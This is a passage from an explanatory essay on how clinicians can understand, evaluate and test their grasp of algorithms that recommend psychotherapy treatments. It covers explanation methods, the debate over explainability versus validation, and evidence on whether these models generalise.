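When inputs overlap, their contributions can also differ between models that make the same recommendations. Suppose the model also had an input for receiving unemployment benefit, and that everyone without a job, and only those people, received it. The model could put a weight of 2 on unemployment and 0 on the benefit, or 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. All three versions would give every patient the same recommendation. But unemployment would contribute 1.6 and the benefit nothing in the first version, unemployment nothing and the benefit 1.6 in the second, and each would contribute 0.8 in the third.

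Partial overlap can even change the direction of a bar. Suppose unemployed patients have five traits on average, the overall average is still four, and 20% of patients with exactly four traits are unemployed. If the calculation adds the patient's unemployment first, her expected number of traits should also rise to five, so the expected difference rises from −0.6 to 1.25. Adding her actual count of four then lowers the difference to 1.0. In the reverse order, the traits change nothing and unemployment adds 1.6. Averaging the two orders gives unemployment +1.725 and traits −0.125. The traits now appear to favour CBT because she has fewer than the average unemployed patient, even though more traits always favour counselling in the formula. Software that treats the inputs as independent would still report a contribution of 0 for traits.

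Another method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple regression to the results. Kelly and colleagues note that its explanations can be inconsistent because the method depends on these alterations and fits a new regression each time. They prefer a readable model to either method because an explanation added afterwards only approximates how a complex model reached its decision.

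### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the patient's data that would have changed the recommendation, such as "if the patient had a job, the advice would be CBT". The software finds one by altering the data and rerunning the model until the recommendation changes, usually looking for the smallest change that works. For the invented patient, only a different employment status would change the recommendation.

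This helps the therapist decide which facts to check. If the patient is on long sick leave from a job she still holds, somebody may have recorded her as unemployed, and the therapist now knows that this one entry determines the recommendation. A contribution chart would show that unemployment mattered, but it wouldn't directly show that correcting the entry would reverse the recommendation.

A counterfactual does not show whether either recommendation is good. It can also make a small difference between therapies look decisive, because the recommendation flips in the same way whether their predicted outcomes differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points. When an algorithm uses many inputs, there are usually many ways to flip its recommendation, and the software has to select which to display. Poorly designed software might display an unrealistic one, for example by lowering a patient's depression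 score to almost nothing while leaving the severe impairment that came with it. A patient who hears that she would get CBT "with a job" may also think she is being advised to find work first.

### Similar past patients

Software can also search the records for the patients most similar to the current one and show what treatment they had and how they fared, which clinicians often ask about. The designer has to decide how to measure similarity, typically by combining the differences on each input into a single distance.

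Showing a therapist the most similar past patients can reveal that the current patient is unusual. If the closest match to a 70-year-old is 45, the therapist has a good reason to doubt the forecast. But comparisons between small groups are unreliable. Suppose that among the 20 most similar patients, five of the ten who had CBT recovered, as did six of the ten who had counselling. The groups differ by only one recovery. Patients may also have chosen their therapy for reasons that aren't in the records, and two people with the same scores may otherwise be very different.

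Whether similar patients' records explain a recommendation depends on the model. A nearest-neighbour model computes its prediction from the closest records, so showing them to a clinician accurately explains the prediction. A regression model uses weights fitted to all the training patients. Showing 20 similar records next to its output gives the clinician more evidence about the patient but doesn't explain how the model reached its prediction.

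### Displays of uncertainty

A single figure such as "panic treatment, 55%" doesn't show how stable the estimate is. The Danish model estimates this using Monte Carlo dropout. For each patient, the model runs 100 times, each time with a random 5% of its connections switched off, which produces 100 slightly different sets of probabilities. The screen shows each treatment's results as a violin plot, a shape that is thickest where most of the results fall. The plot's position along the scale shows the probability the model gives the treatment, and how far it stretches shows how much that probability varies between runs.

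Kelly and colleagues give the example of a patient with a PHQ-9 score of 15 and signs of moderate panic disorder. The psychologists had chosen panic treatment, which the model also ranked first, but its violin plot was wide and overlapped with the one for depression treatment. A clinician who saw only the top recommendation would not have known that depression treatment was also a serious candidate in the model's output.

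The violin plots show how sensitive the forecast is to small changes in the model, but they cannot reveal an error that all 100 runs share. Every run uses weights learned from the same psychologists' decisions, so if those psychologists consistently overlooked something, the violins could be narrow and still be in the wrong place. The designers' choice of how many connections to switch off also affects the width, and switching off 20% would generally spread the results further than switching off 5%. A narrow violin does not show that the model is well calibrated.

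Psychologists who would use this display found it easy to read. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists on the service's screening team while they tried a prototype on four invented patients. The psychologists kept mixing up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but interpreted the plots correctly. One said that if the violins overlapped too much, the team would need to review the case.

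Below the violin plots, bars showed which inputs counted for and against each treatment. The bars helped most with an invented patient who was afraid of bridges and heights. The psychologists normally relied on questionnaire totals, and his were all low. The model recommended treatment for specific phobia, and the bars drew attention to an answer in which he had reported a phobia. Several of the psychologists had overlooked this answer, which they could check in the record for themselves.

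All five psychologists considered the lack of patients' written comments a serious limitation. One explained that an application can look like clear-cut depression from the scores, while the text shows that the service should turn the person down. No violin plot or bar chart could reveal such a mistake, because the model isn't given the text. The psychologists would have let the software send clear cases on to an interview if it checked for suicide risk, but they didn't want it to reject anyone.

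They also wanted reasons that the bars do not give. When a demographic fact appeared in the chart, some asked why it should matter, and one said the chart "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". Kelly and colleagues suggest adding "what-if" plots, which show how the prediction changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. Such a plot would help psychologists explore the model, much as a counterfactual does. But it would still describe the model's calculations without explaining why, for example, a previous diagnosis goes with a particular treatment.

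These interviews are weak evidence that the display leads to sound judgements. The interviewer had also designed the model, and the psychologists saw no figures on its accuracy. They trusted the model more when it agreed with them, and the researchers acknowledge that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias.

Kelly and colleagues also propose replacing the violin plots with a traffic light, to save time. A method called conformal prediction would give each patient a set of treatments, with a mathematical guarantee about how often such sets contain the right one. The light would be green if the set contained one treatment, amber if it contained several, and red if it was empty. The clinician would still need to know that "right" in this model means the treatment the psychologists chose. The guarantee would apply on average across patients like those in the records, not to any one individual.

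### Clinical rules of thumb

Therapists already use many if–then rules, and software can phrase its explanations in the same way. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* describes an example from routine outcome monitoring, in which patients regularly fill in questionnaires during therapy. Many monitoring systems alert the therapist when a patient is "not on track" to improve as expected. The therapist can then look at likely causes, such as a poor working relationship or a recent loss of social support.

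A rule like this gives the therapist a next step, which most of the other displays do not, but it does not explain the alert. A patient whose scores jumped after one bad weekend and a patient who has been getting worse for two months might both trigger it, and the therapist would work through the same list for each. *eXplainable AI for routine outcome monitoring and clinical feedback* (2024), in the journal *Counselling and Psychotherapy Research*, applies methods for explaining model output to this kind of system.

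A rule explains a recommendation faithfully only if the software used it to make that recommendation. StratCare applies some national guidelines as fixed rules, so "this diagnosis requires high-intensity therapy" can be the true reason for its recommendation. If a program finds a suitable guideline after a statistical model has made the choice, the guideline may support the choice but did not cause it.

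Dalal, Tilwani and Sheth (2023), in *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability using Clinical Practice Guidelines*, propose building clinical concepts into a model that looks for signs of depression in text. They compiled a structured vocabulary from the PHQ-9 and added a component that links phrases in the text to it. For example, it could link a phrase about lying awake to the PHQ-9 item on sleep, and a clinician who read the whole sentence might notice that a newborn baby was keeping the writer up. But an explanation limited to this vocabulary could not mention a bereavement, because the PHQ-9 has no item on it.

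### Reasons in prose

Clinicians find prose much easier to take in than charts of individual words. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that reads interview transcripts and classifies young people as healthy or at high risk of psychosis. The study used 943 transcripts from 581 people. The program divides each interview into 15 symptom areas, a language model summarises each part in the third person, and a smaller language model classifies each summary. The most common classification is the final result. All three versions of the classifier were right on more than 90% of test transcripts, although calling everyone high-risk would have been right on about 84%.

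The researchers used SHAP to work out how much each word contributed. They presented the results in seven formats and asked 28 clinical experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, to rate how interpretable each format was.

| Format | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with influential words coloured | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom areas | 3.71 |
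| Short narrative with a quotation | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred the four formats that included sentences to the two word-based ones, but the differences among those four were not statistically significant. In a questionnaire that took about ten minutes, the experts rated how interpretable the formats seemed. Fong and colleagues did not check whether the experts understood why the program classified anyone as high-risk.

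The popular narratives are also further removed from the calculation than the unpopular word charts. To write one, a third language model takes the sentence with the highest SHAP score, adds the sentences around it and picks a quotation from the original transcript. In the published example, the influential sentence describes someone who constantly dwells on past problems. The narrative also mentions bouts of intense guilt at least once a week, and a reader cannot tell whether these affected the result. The quotation cannot have affected the result directly, because the classifier works from the summaries, not the interviewee's own words. One expert wrote that it was unclear whether the system had used the full transcript or only the summary.

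An automated check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted the source text. A clinician who has the transcript could catch such mistakes. But the check measured only whether the narratives were consistent with the text. A narrative could describe the interview accurately and still be wrong about why the program classified the person as high-risk.

A general-purpose chatbot has no separate classifier to compare its reasons with. If a therapist asks it to choose between CBT and counselling and then asks why, it writes the reasons in the same way as any other text. These reasons may be sensible and may match the research on the two therapies without being what determined the answer.

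A therapist can test a chatbot's stated reasons by changing one fact about the patient at a time. Suppose the chatbot recommends counselling and gives the patient's severe symptoms as the reason. If it still recommends counselling after the therapist changes the symptoms to mild, severity probably wasn't needed for the recommendation. If it switches to CBT when the patient has a job, but never mentions employment, its reasons omit a fact that affected the recommendation. The therapist should ask each version several times, each in a new conversation, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The test can expose an unfaithful reason, but passing it in a few cases doesn't guarantee that the reasons given for the next patient will be faithful.

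Some chatbots also display a "reasoning trace", a long passage of intermediate text that precedes the answer. In *The Agony of Opacity*, which focuses on distressed people who turn to chatbots for support, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue against presenting these traces as authoritative. They suggest that extra information may make users less watchful because it makes the output seem more valid, though they did not test this. They also cite a review which found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainability and interpretability had tested whether human participants could understand the explanations.

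## Must a clinician know how the algorithm works, or only that it works?

Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think clinicians should worry less about how an algorithm works and more about whether anyone has tested it properly, because a recommendation can be bad even when the explanation of how the algorithm reached it is accurate. Others reply that a clinician who knows nothing about how the algorithm works can't tell when the test results don't apply. Most of this debate is about general medicine, often deep neural networks that read scans. Psychotherapy mostly uses much simpler models, which have much less evidence supporting them than a new drug does.

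### The comparison with drugs

The best-known argument for relying on evidence alone compares opaque algorithms with drugs such as aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still can't fully explain why lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to prescribe both drugs, because patients who took them got better.

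The argument is that doctors not only use treatments without knowing how they work but are right to, because theories about mechanism have often misled them. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later found that patients did just as well after smaller operations. Another premise is that human judgement is opaque too. An assessor who chooses counselling for a patient can give reasons afterwards, but nobody can inspect the process that produced the choice. If clinicians may rely on unexplained drugs and on colleagues' judgement, they may also rely on an unexplained algorithm that has passed equally good tests. And if the opaque model is more accurate, choosing a simpler one will harm some patients.

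Psychotherapists are in a similar position with their own treatments. Trials show that CBT relieves depression, but researchers still disagree about which parts of it cause the improvement.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe. Knowing that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts examine and use it gives them enough reason to trust it. By the same reasoning, a therapist wouldn't need to understand even the evidence for an algorithm, as long as someone competent had checked it.

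### Reliability without transparency

The philosophers Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support this position with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's result, even if they can't follow the calculation, as long as the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff may believe the chemotherapy dose that a program calculates because the program is reliable.

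Someone still has to show that the algorithm is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of support: checks against known solutions and real data, tests of whether the results merely reflect the designers' choices, a record in use, and expert judgement. For the algorithm that chooses between CBT and counselling, the 350 test cases provide some evidence from real data. To test the effect of the designers' choices, researchers could refit the model with a different method for filling in missing answers and see how many patients' recommendations changed. A record in use takes years to build. A therapist who relies on reliability alone can ask about all of this evidence without knowing the model's weights.

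Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace this kind of support. If a second program explains the first, the user needs a reason to believe the second program's explanation, and a third program used to check it would need checking too. This objection works against a chart that approximates a neural network, but it has much less force against a small regression, where the formula that explains the recommendation is the one that produced it. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as additional support for an algorithm's reliability, so they disagree with their opponents less than their title suggests.

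They also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the forecast and say they are putting safety first. Similarly, a therapist may believe that CBT gives a patient a slightly better chance of remission and still offer counselling, because the patient has tried CBT and hated it. To decide well, the therapist needs to know how large the predicted difference is and which outcome it refers to.

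### Explanations that reassure without justifying

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, review how explanation methods fail when clinicians apply them to individual patients. Until better methods exist, Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

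Babic and colleagues explain why these methods can't justify a recommendation. The usual method fits a simple model to a black box's predictions. The simple model can't match the black box perfectly, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. The clinician therefore reads one model's reasons while following another's advice, and may get what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. They think a plausible explanation could also make users overconfident.

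*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) answers several of these criticisms. One is that clinicians can't judge whether the explanation for an individual patient makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues think this applies mainly to images. If software highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor can't know whether the model recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place. Medical records are different because an entry such as a glucose level has a clear meaning, so a doctor can ask whether it should affect the model's output.

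Treatment-recommendation algorithms in psychotherapy mostly use questionnaire scores and facts such as employment, so this reply suits them well. But a familiar label can still mislead. The Danish model's "GAD-7" score could do so because it is weighted unusually.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts after-the-fact explanations, but in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she concluded that designers should instead build a readable model from the start. She rejected the assumption that readable models must be less accurate, arguing that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of well-organised, meaningful items. Babic and colleagues largely agree about data of this kind. They expect readable models to lose accuracy mainly in tasks with enormous numbers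 of inputs, such as image recognition and genetic analysis.

The psychotherapy evidence mostly supports Rudin on this point. Lees (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Psychological Treatment Selection*, reviewed 24 studies that used machine learning to predict how depressed patients would fare in CBT. The most common methods were the elastic net and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Lees found no type of model clearly more accurate than the others and suggested that readable ones may have an advantage. StratCare, the Danish model and the algorithm for choosing between CBT and counselling all add up weighted items. SilverCloud's neural network is an exception, but a service choosing a tool for its first interviews can often get one that a statistician can read without losing any accuracy.

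Accuracy may depend more on the number of inputs. In one of the studies Lees reviewed, a model with 155 inputs had an AUC of 0.82 for remission, against 0.72 for a model with only the ten best. The 155-input model would be harder to read, and patients would need much longer to supply its inputs. The researchers tested both models only on the dataset they had used to build them, so the extra accuracy might disappear in other datasets.

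A well-known case from general medicine shows how a readable model can help. In a 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model used readable rules, and one of them predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have discharged people who needed intensive care. The project's neural network was more accurate, but the researchers did not use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it that nobody could see.

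Defenders of testing can reply that the rule was correct, because patients with asthma were less likely to die given the care they usually received. The mistake would have been to use a forecast of deaths under normal care to decide who could do without that care. A clinician could avoid this mistake without seeing any rules, by knowing what the model predicts and how the patients in its records were treated. But the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule.

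The same thing could happen in psychotherapy. Suppose a service had always given people with a history of self-harm its most experienced therapists, and they had recovered well. A model trained on its records might then link a history of self-harm to good recovery and recommend only brief guided self-help for these patients. Anyone who read the model's weights would probably question the one for self-harm.

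Rudin's argument is a good reason for a service to buy a readable model and have a statistician read it, but it doesn't follow that every therapist must be able to read it. Babic and colleagues point out that even a regression takes some background to understand and that people can misread it. A therapist might likewise misread the two short formulas of the invented model.

Babic and colleagues also make an exception for algorithms that allocate a scarce resource, such as dialysis machines. They say these may need to be interpretable even if this makes them less accurate, because people are owed a fair and open procedure. High-intensity therapy is scarce in the NHS, and StratCare recommends who should go straight to it, using employment, race and ethnicity among its inputs. So even these critics of explainability would have grounds to want an open formula for StratCare.

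### The broken leg

Both sides of the debate cite hospital imaging machines. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors take responsibility for using MRI machines without fully understanding them. Cinà and colleagues reply to the comparison between AI and drugs that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because these machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. Both points are right, because operators need to know when a machine will produce a bad image, but this takes much less knowledge than a physicist has of how the machine works.

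Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, described the equivalent problem for predictions in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but any sensible person would now ignore its forecast.

A therapist can also face a "broken leg" case, where a fact the algorithm doesn't consider makes its recommendation wrong. Suppose StratCare labels a patient "standard" and recommends guided self-help, but the patient can't read well enough to use the workbook. To see the problem, the therapist has to know that literacy isn't among StratCare's inputs and that the treatment involves a lot of reading, but doesn't need to know how the algorithm weights its inputs.

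The weights a model gives its inputs matter more when the model already has part of the new information. Suppose the therapist learns that a patient sleeps three hours a night. The PHQ-9 has a question about sleep, so the forecast already reflects some of this. To judge how much to adjust the forecast, the therapist would need to know how heavily sleep counts in the model, and few could work that out. The broken-leg argument therefore gives every clinician a reason to learn a model's inputs, but it supports learning the calculation only when new information overlaps with what the model already has.

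The main objection is that clinicians see exceptions where there are none. Meehl's example works because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly keeps the professor at home. A therapist's impression that a client "seemed guarded" is much harder to verify, and its effect on therapy is uncertain. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about health and behaviour with those of a formula or fixed rule. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians often did equally well, but they were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview data, even though a therapist would expect an interview to reveal exceptions. A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), which focused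 on mental health practitioners, found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in its most rigorous set of comparisons.

These results are a good reason to be strict about exceptions. A therapist who departs from a recommendation should be able to name a fact the model lacks and say why it changes the likely outcome. But the averages don't show that any particular algorithm deserves this deference. They come from many kinds of prediction, such as diagnoses and success at college, while a treatment-recommendation algorithm has to predict which of two therapies will help a patient more. A formula that doesn't work on a clinic's patients also doesn't have the average formula's advantage.

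### How well have researchers tested these models?

The drug comparison depends on someone having done the equivalent of a drug trial, and for medical software this often hasn't happened. Babic and colleagues note that the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a product already on the market, usually without clinical trials. A doctor who trusts such a device because it is "FDA-cleared" has much weaker grounds than one who trusts an approved drug.

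In psychotherapy, StratCare has been tested in a randomised trial, but most prediction models have not. Lees judged only four of the 24 studies to be at low risk of bias. Nineteen were at high risk, mostly because they had too few patients for the number of inputs, and one was unclear. Eight had fewer than 100 patients. One study reported that brain scans could predict remission with 79% accuracy, but it had only 16 patients, so replacing a few of them could have changed that figure considerably. In another study, of 62 people with depression after a stroke, the model explained 44% of the variation in outcomes among the patients used to build it, but only 13% among patients left out of the fitting.

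Lees considered six studies the most rigorous because they tested the finished model on a separate sample. In four of them, the predictions remained statistically significant, which she takes as evidence that such models can generalise. However, in all four, the researchers split one dataset to build and test the model, which isn't external validation by the definition used here.

Only one of the six, a 2021 study by van Bronswijk and colleagues, tested predictions on a trial other than the one used to build the model. The researchers built a model in each of two trials that compared CBT with interpersonal therapy. In one trial, patients who received the therapy their own trial's model favoured did better than those who did not, by a substantial 0.71 standard deviations. In the other, the difference was only 0.09. When the researchers swapped the models between the trials, the differences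 were 0.16 and 0.27, and neither was statistically significant. Some inputs were missing from one trial or the other, which made the test harder to pass.

A statistically significant result can also be too small to matter much. In the largest of the four successful studies, patients who received CBT when the model favoured it scored 7.4 on the Hamilton depression scale after treatment, and those who received a treatment it didn't favour scored 8.8. That 1.4-point gap is less than half the 3 points that DeRubeis and colleagues took as the smallest clinically important difference. For the algorithm that chooses between CBT and counselling, the AUC fell from 0.67 in the training sample to 0.59 in the test sample.

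*Personalized treatment selection in routine care* (2021) describes a model from the University of Trier in Germany that recommends either CBT or psychodynamic therapy, which explores a patient's inner conflicts and relationships. Its developers built the model from the records of 966 outpatients and tested it on another 413. Patients who had received their recommended therapy did significantly better than the others in the first group, but not in the second. Among the half of the test patients with the largest predicted benefit, though, symptoms fell by an average of 52.6% with the recommended therapy and 38.4% with the other one. If that result holds up elsewhere, therapists should give the model's advice weight only when it predicts a large difference between the two therapies, so they would need to see the size of that difference as well as the recommendation.

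The most demanding test comes from psychiatry. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from 1,513 patients in five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They trained elastic-net models on up to 217 inputs to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. The table shows the models' average balanced accuracy in four kinds of test, where chance is 0.50.

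| Patients used for the test | Balanced accuracy | Tests significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients who trained the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Patients held back from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| A fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with random forests and with other definitions of improvement. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the right facts, or outcomes may depend heavily on local circumstances. We don't know whether talking therapies would do better or worse than antipsychotics in this respect, because nobody has tested them across as many trials.

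These failures weaken the comparison with drugs. A lithium tablet contains the same substance everywhere, though people respond to it differently, whereas a prediction model summarizes how certain facts about patients were associated with outcomes in one place. Those associations can differ between services. Evidence that an algorithm works therefore applies to the setting where it was tested, and a therapist has to know whether that setting is like her own.

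Clinicians could have checked every weight in these elastic nets for plausibility without learning whether the predictions would hold in another trial. They couldn't have relied on the patients looking similar either, because Chekroud and colleagues found little sign that predictions carried over even between the most similar trials. A clinician can notice an unusual fact that makes a prediction wrong for one patient, but someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients to find out that a model fails throughout a service.

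The weights also vary from study to study. In the studies Lees reviewed, one model linked being male with better results after CBT and another linked it with worse ones. One model linked older age with better results, while two linked younger age with them. Unemployment was more consistent, with five studies linking it to worse results. A therapist who learned from one model's weights that men respond poorly to CBT would have learned about that model and its sample, and might be wrong to apply that pattern to her next male patient.

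A service can check a model more directly by running it on data from its own past patients and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Chekroud and colleagues suggest a similar approach, where a large provider builds a model from its own records and tests it on later patients in the same setting, but they warn that the model may still fail elsewhere. The service should also compare the results with its existing decisions, which usually haven't been validated either.

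## How can one test whether a clinician follows a model?

A service has to test its clinicians as well as the model to find out whether they understand it. Most researchers ask people whether they understand, which is quick but unreliable. A better test is a task that people who misunderstand the model will probably fail.

### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, the students rated their understanding lower than before.

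Explanations of algorithms can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues had 147 people without technical training explore a model through SHAP explanations. The participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

An explanation can also persuade people without giving them any information. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. With 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

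In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried such "placebo" explanations in software that recommends meals. People trusted the software about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one. The study had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference. But anyone who asks therapists to rate an explanation could include an empty one for comparison, such as "the algorithm found counselling to be the most suitable treatment for this patient". If therapists rate it as highly as the real explanation, the ratings don't show that the real one taught them anything.

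A person may also understand a chart but not the model behind it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which most of the experts found the display easy to interpret and could pick out the main influences on a prediction, but still did not understand the model. If a questionnaire asks only "Did you understand?", a yes could refer to the chart or to the model.

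### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, a person predicts what the model will output for a new case. The clinician first studies the model, or its explanations for several patients. The tester then shows her a new patient's data without the recommendation, asks what the model will recommend, and compares her answer with the real output. The invented patient has a PHQ-9 score of 16, no job and four difficult personality traits, and the model recommends counselling for her by 1.0 point. A forward-simulation item could be:

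> Suppose this patient's PHQ-9 score is 24 instead of 16, and everything else stays the same. Which therapy will the model recommend, and by how many points?

The answer is still counselling by 1.0 point, because severity cancels out of this model's choice. A clinician who answers "counselling, by 3 points" names the right therapy but has a simulation error of 2 points, probably because she thinks severity affects the choice.

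Asking for the size of the gap helps because a guess between two therapies is right half the time. Someone who guessed on all ten such items would get at least eight right about once in 18 attempts. If the model recommended counselling for 80% of the patients in the test, a clinician could score 80% by always answering "counselling". The tester should also include patients for whom the model's choice differs from what most therapists would choose, because otherwise therapists can do well by giving their own opinion.

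Forward simulation doesn't show whether the clinician knows how good the model is, since she could correctly predict every output of a model that has no value. The test also suits only simple models, because nobody could work out the output of SilverCloud's neural network in their head.

Counterfactual simulation starts from a recommendation the clinician can see and asks what would change it. Doshi-Velez and Kim described both kinds of simulation in their 2017 paper on interpretability. An item for the same patient could be:

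> The model recommends counselling. Which one of these changes would make it recommend CBT? (a) Her PHQ-9 score is 10 instead of 16. (b) She has no difficult personality traits. (c) She has a job. (d) None of these.

The correct answer is (c). A clinician who picks (a) wrongly thinks severity affects the choice. One who picks (b) is right about the direction of the effect but overestimates its size, since removing all four traits only produces a tie.

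A clinician can pass this item by remembering that employment determines the recommendation, without knowing that the predicted difference is only 1 point. If the software displays counterfactuals, the test must use a patient she hasn't seen, because otherwise she can read the answer off the screen. She may also give the right answer while wrongly assuming that finding a job would make CBT work better.

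### Stating the model's scope and limits

A clinician can also answer ordinary exam questions about what the model predicts, what it leaves out and how well it has performed. For example:

> The model predicts that this patient will score 11.4 after counselling. Would that score put her in remission? Her mother died last month. Does the prediction account for this? How often does the model recommend the wrong therapy?

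The first answer is no, because remission requires a score below 10. The second is also no, because bereavement isn't one of the inputs. Nobody knows the third answer, because nobody has tested this model. The third question can help identify people who give a plausible figure instead of admitting they don't have one.

These questions need no mathematics, and a service could write a set for any model, including a neural network. Their weakness is that they test memory. A therapist may know that the model ignores bereavement but not think of this when treating a bereaved patient. She might also learn the answers from a leaflet and forget them within a month.

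### Catching a planted error

To test whether clinicians use what they know, the tester can hide mistakes among ordinary cases and ask them to accept or question each recommendation. The mistake can be in the patient's data:

> The referral letter says the patient is a teacher on sick leave and still has her job. The intake form lists her as unemployed. The model recommends counselling. What do you do?

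A good answer is to correct the form and run the model again, which changes the recommendation to CBT.

The mistake can also be in the model. Suppose the same patient had a PHQ-9 score of 3 at intake. The model would predict 7.2 after CBT and 6.2 after counselling. The data would be correct and the software would be working as designed, but the model would predict that her score would at least double after either therapy. This happens because the formulas add fixed amounts for unemployment and traits, however mild the symptoms are. A clinician who looked only at the recommendation would miss this error.

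The test should include sound recommendations as well as flawed ones, because a clinician who questions everything will catch every error. If five of 20 recommendations contain errors, the tester should report how many of the five the clinician caught and how many of the other 15 she questioned.

A clinician can find some errors without understanding the model. Anyone who reads the referral letter carefully could notice the wrong employment status. Clinicians who know they are taking a test will also be more alert than usual, and errors in a real service may be much rarer than one in four.

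### Four experiments with apartment prices

Understanding a model's calculation doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 lay people, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a regression model.

Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the researchers varied how they presented the model. It used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two-fact formula was

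price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, about a fifth of the 1,250 participants had no model. The others guessed the model's prediction for each apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-fact formula guessed the predictions best. Those who could see the eight-fact formula did worst, so seeing the formula didn't help by itself.

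Being able to predict the model's output did not lead people to use it better. People who saw the two-fact formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-fact model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but on ordinary apartments they followed the predictions no more closely. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

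The last two apartments were a test of whether people would notice a large mistake. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula priced it at $1,516,000, including $350,000 for the third bathroom alone. People who could see the formula could have noticed this, but on average their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who couldn't see the formula. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

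In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. This time, those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers showed some of the 800 participants a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people again corrected the model less if they saw the formula. With it, people corrected the model more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference.

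Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd apartment. The effect of the message fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The forward-simulation task may also have contributed in the first two experiments, because people who correctly guessed the model's inflated price had just written that price down and may have stuck to it. The task can't be the whole explanation, since the fourth experiment left it out. Still, a tester should avoid using the same patient for both a simulation item and an error item.

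Learning how a model works can also change a person's own judgement. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-fact formula made first estimates that were closer to the model's prediction, even though they had not yet seen it. A therapist who learns that a model tends to recommend counselling for unemployed patients may start doing the same, and her agreement with the model would then no longer be an independent second opinion.

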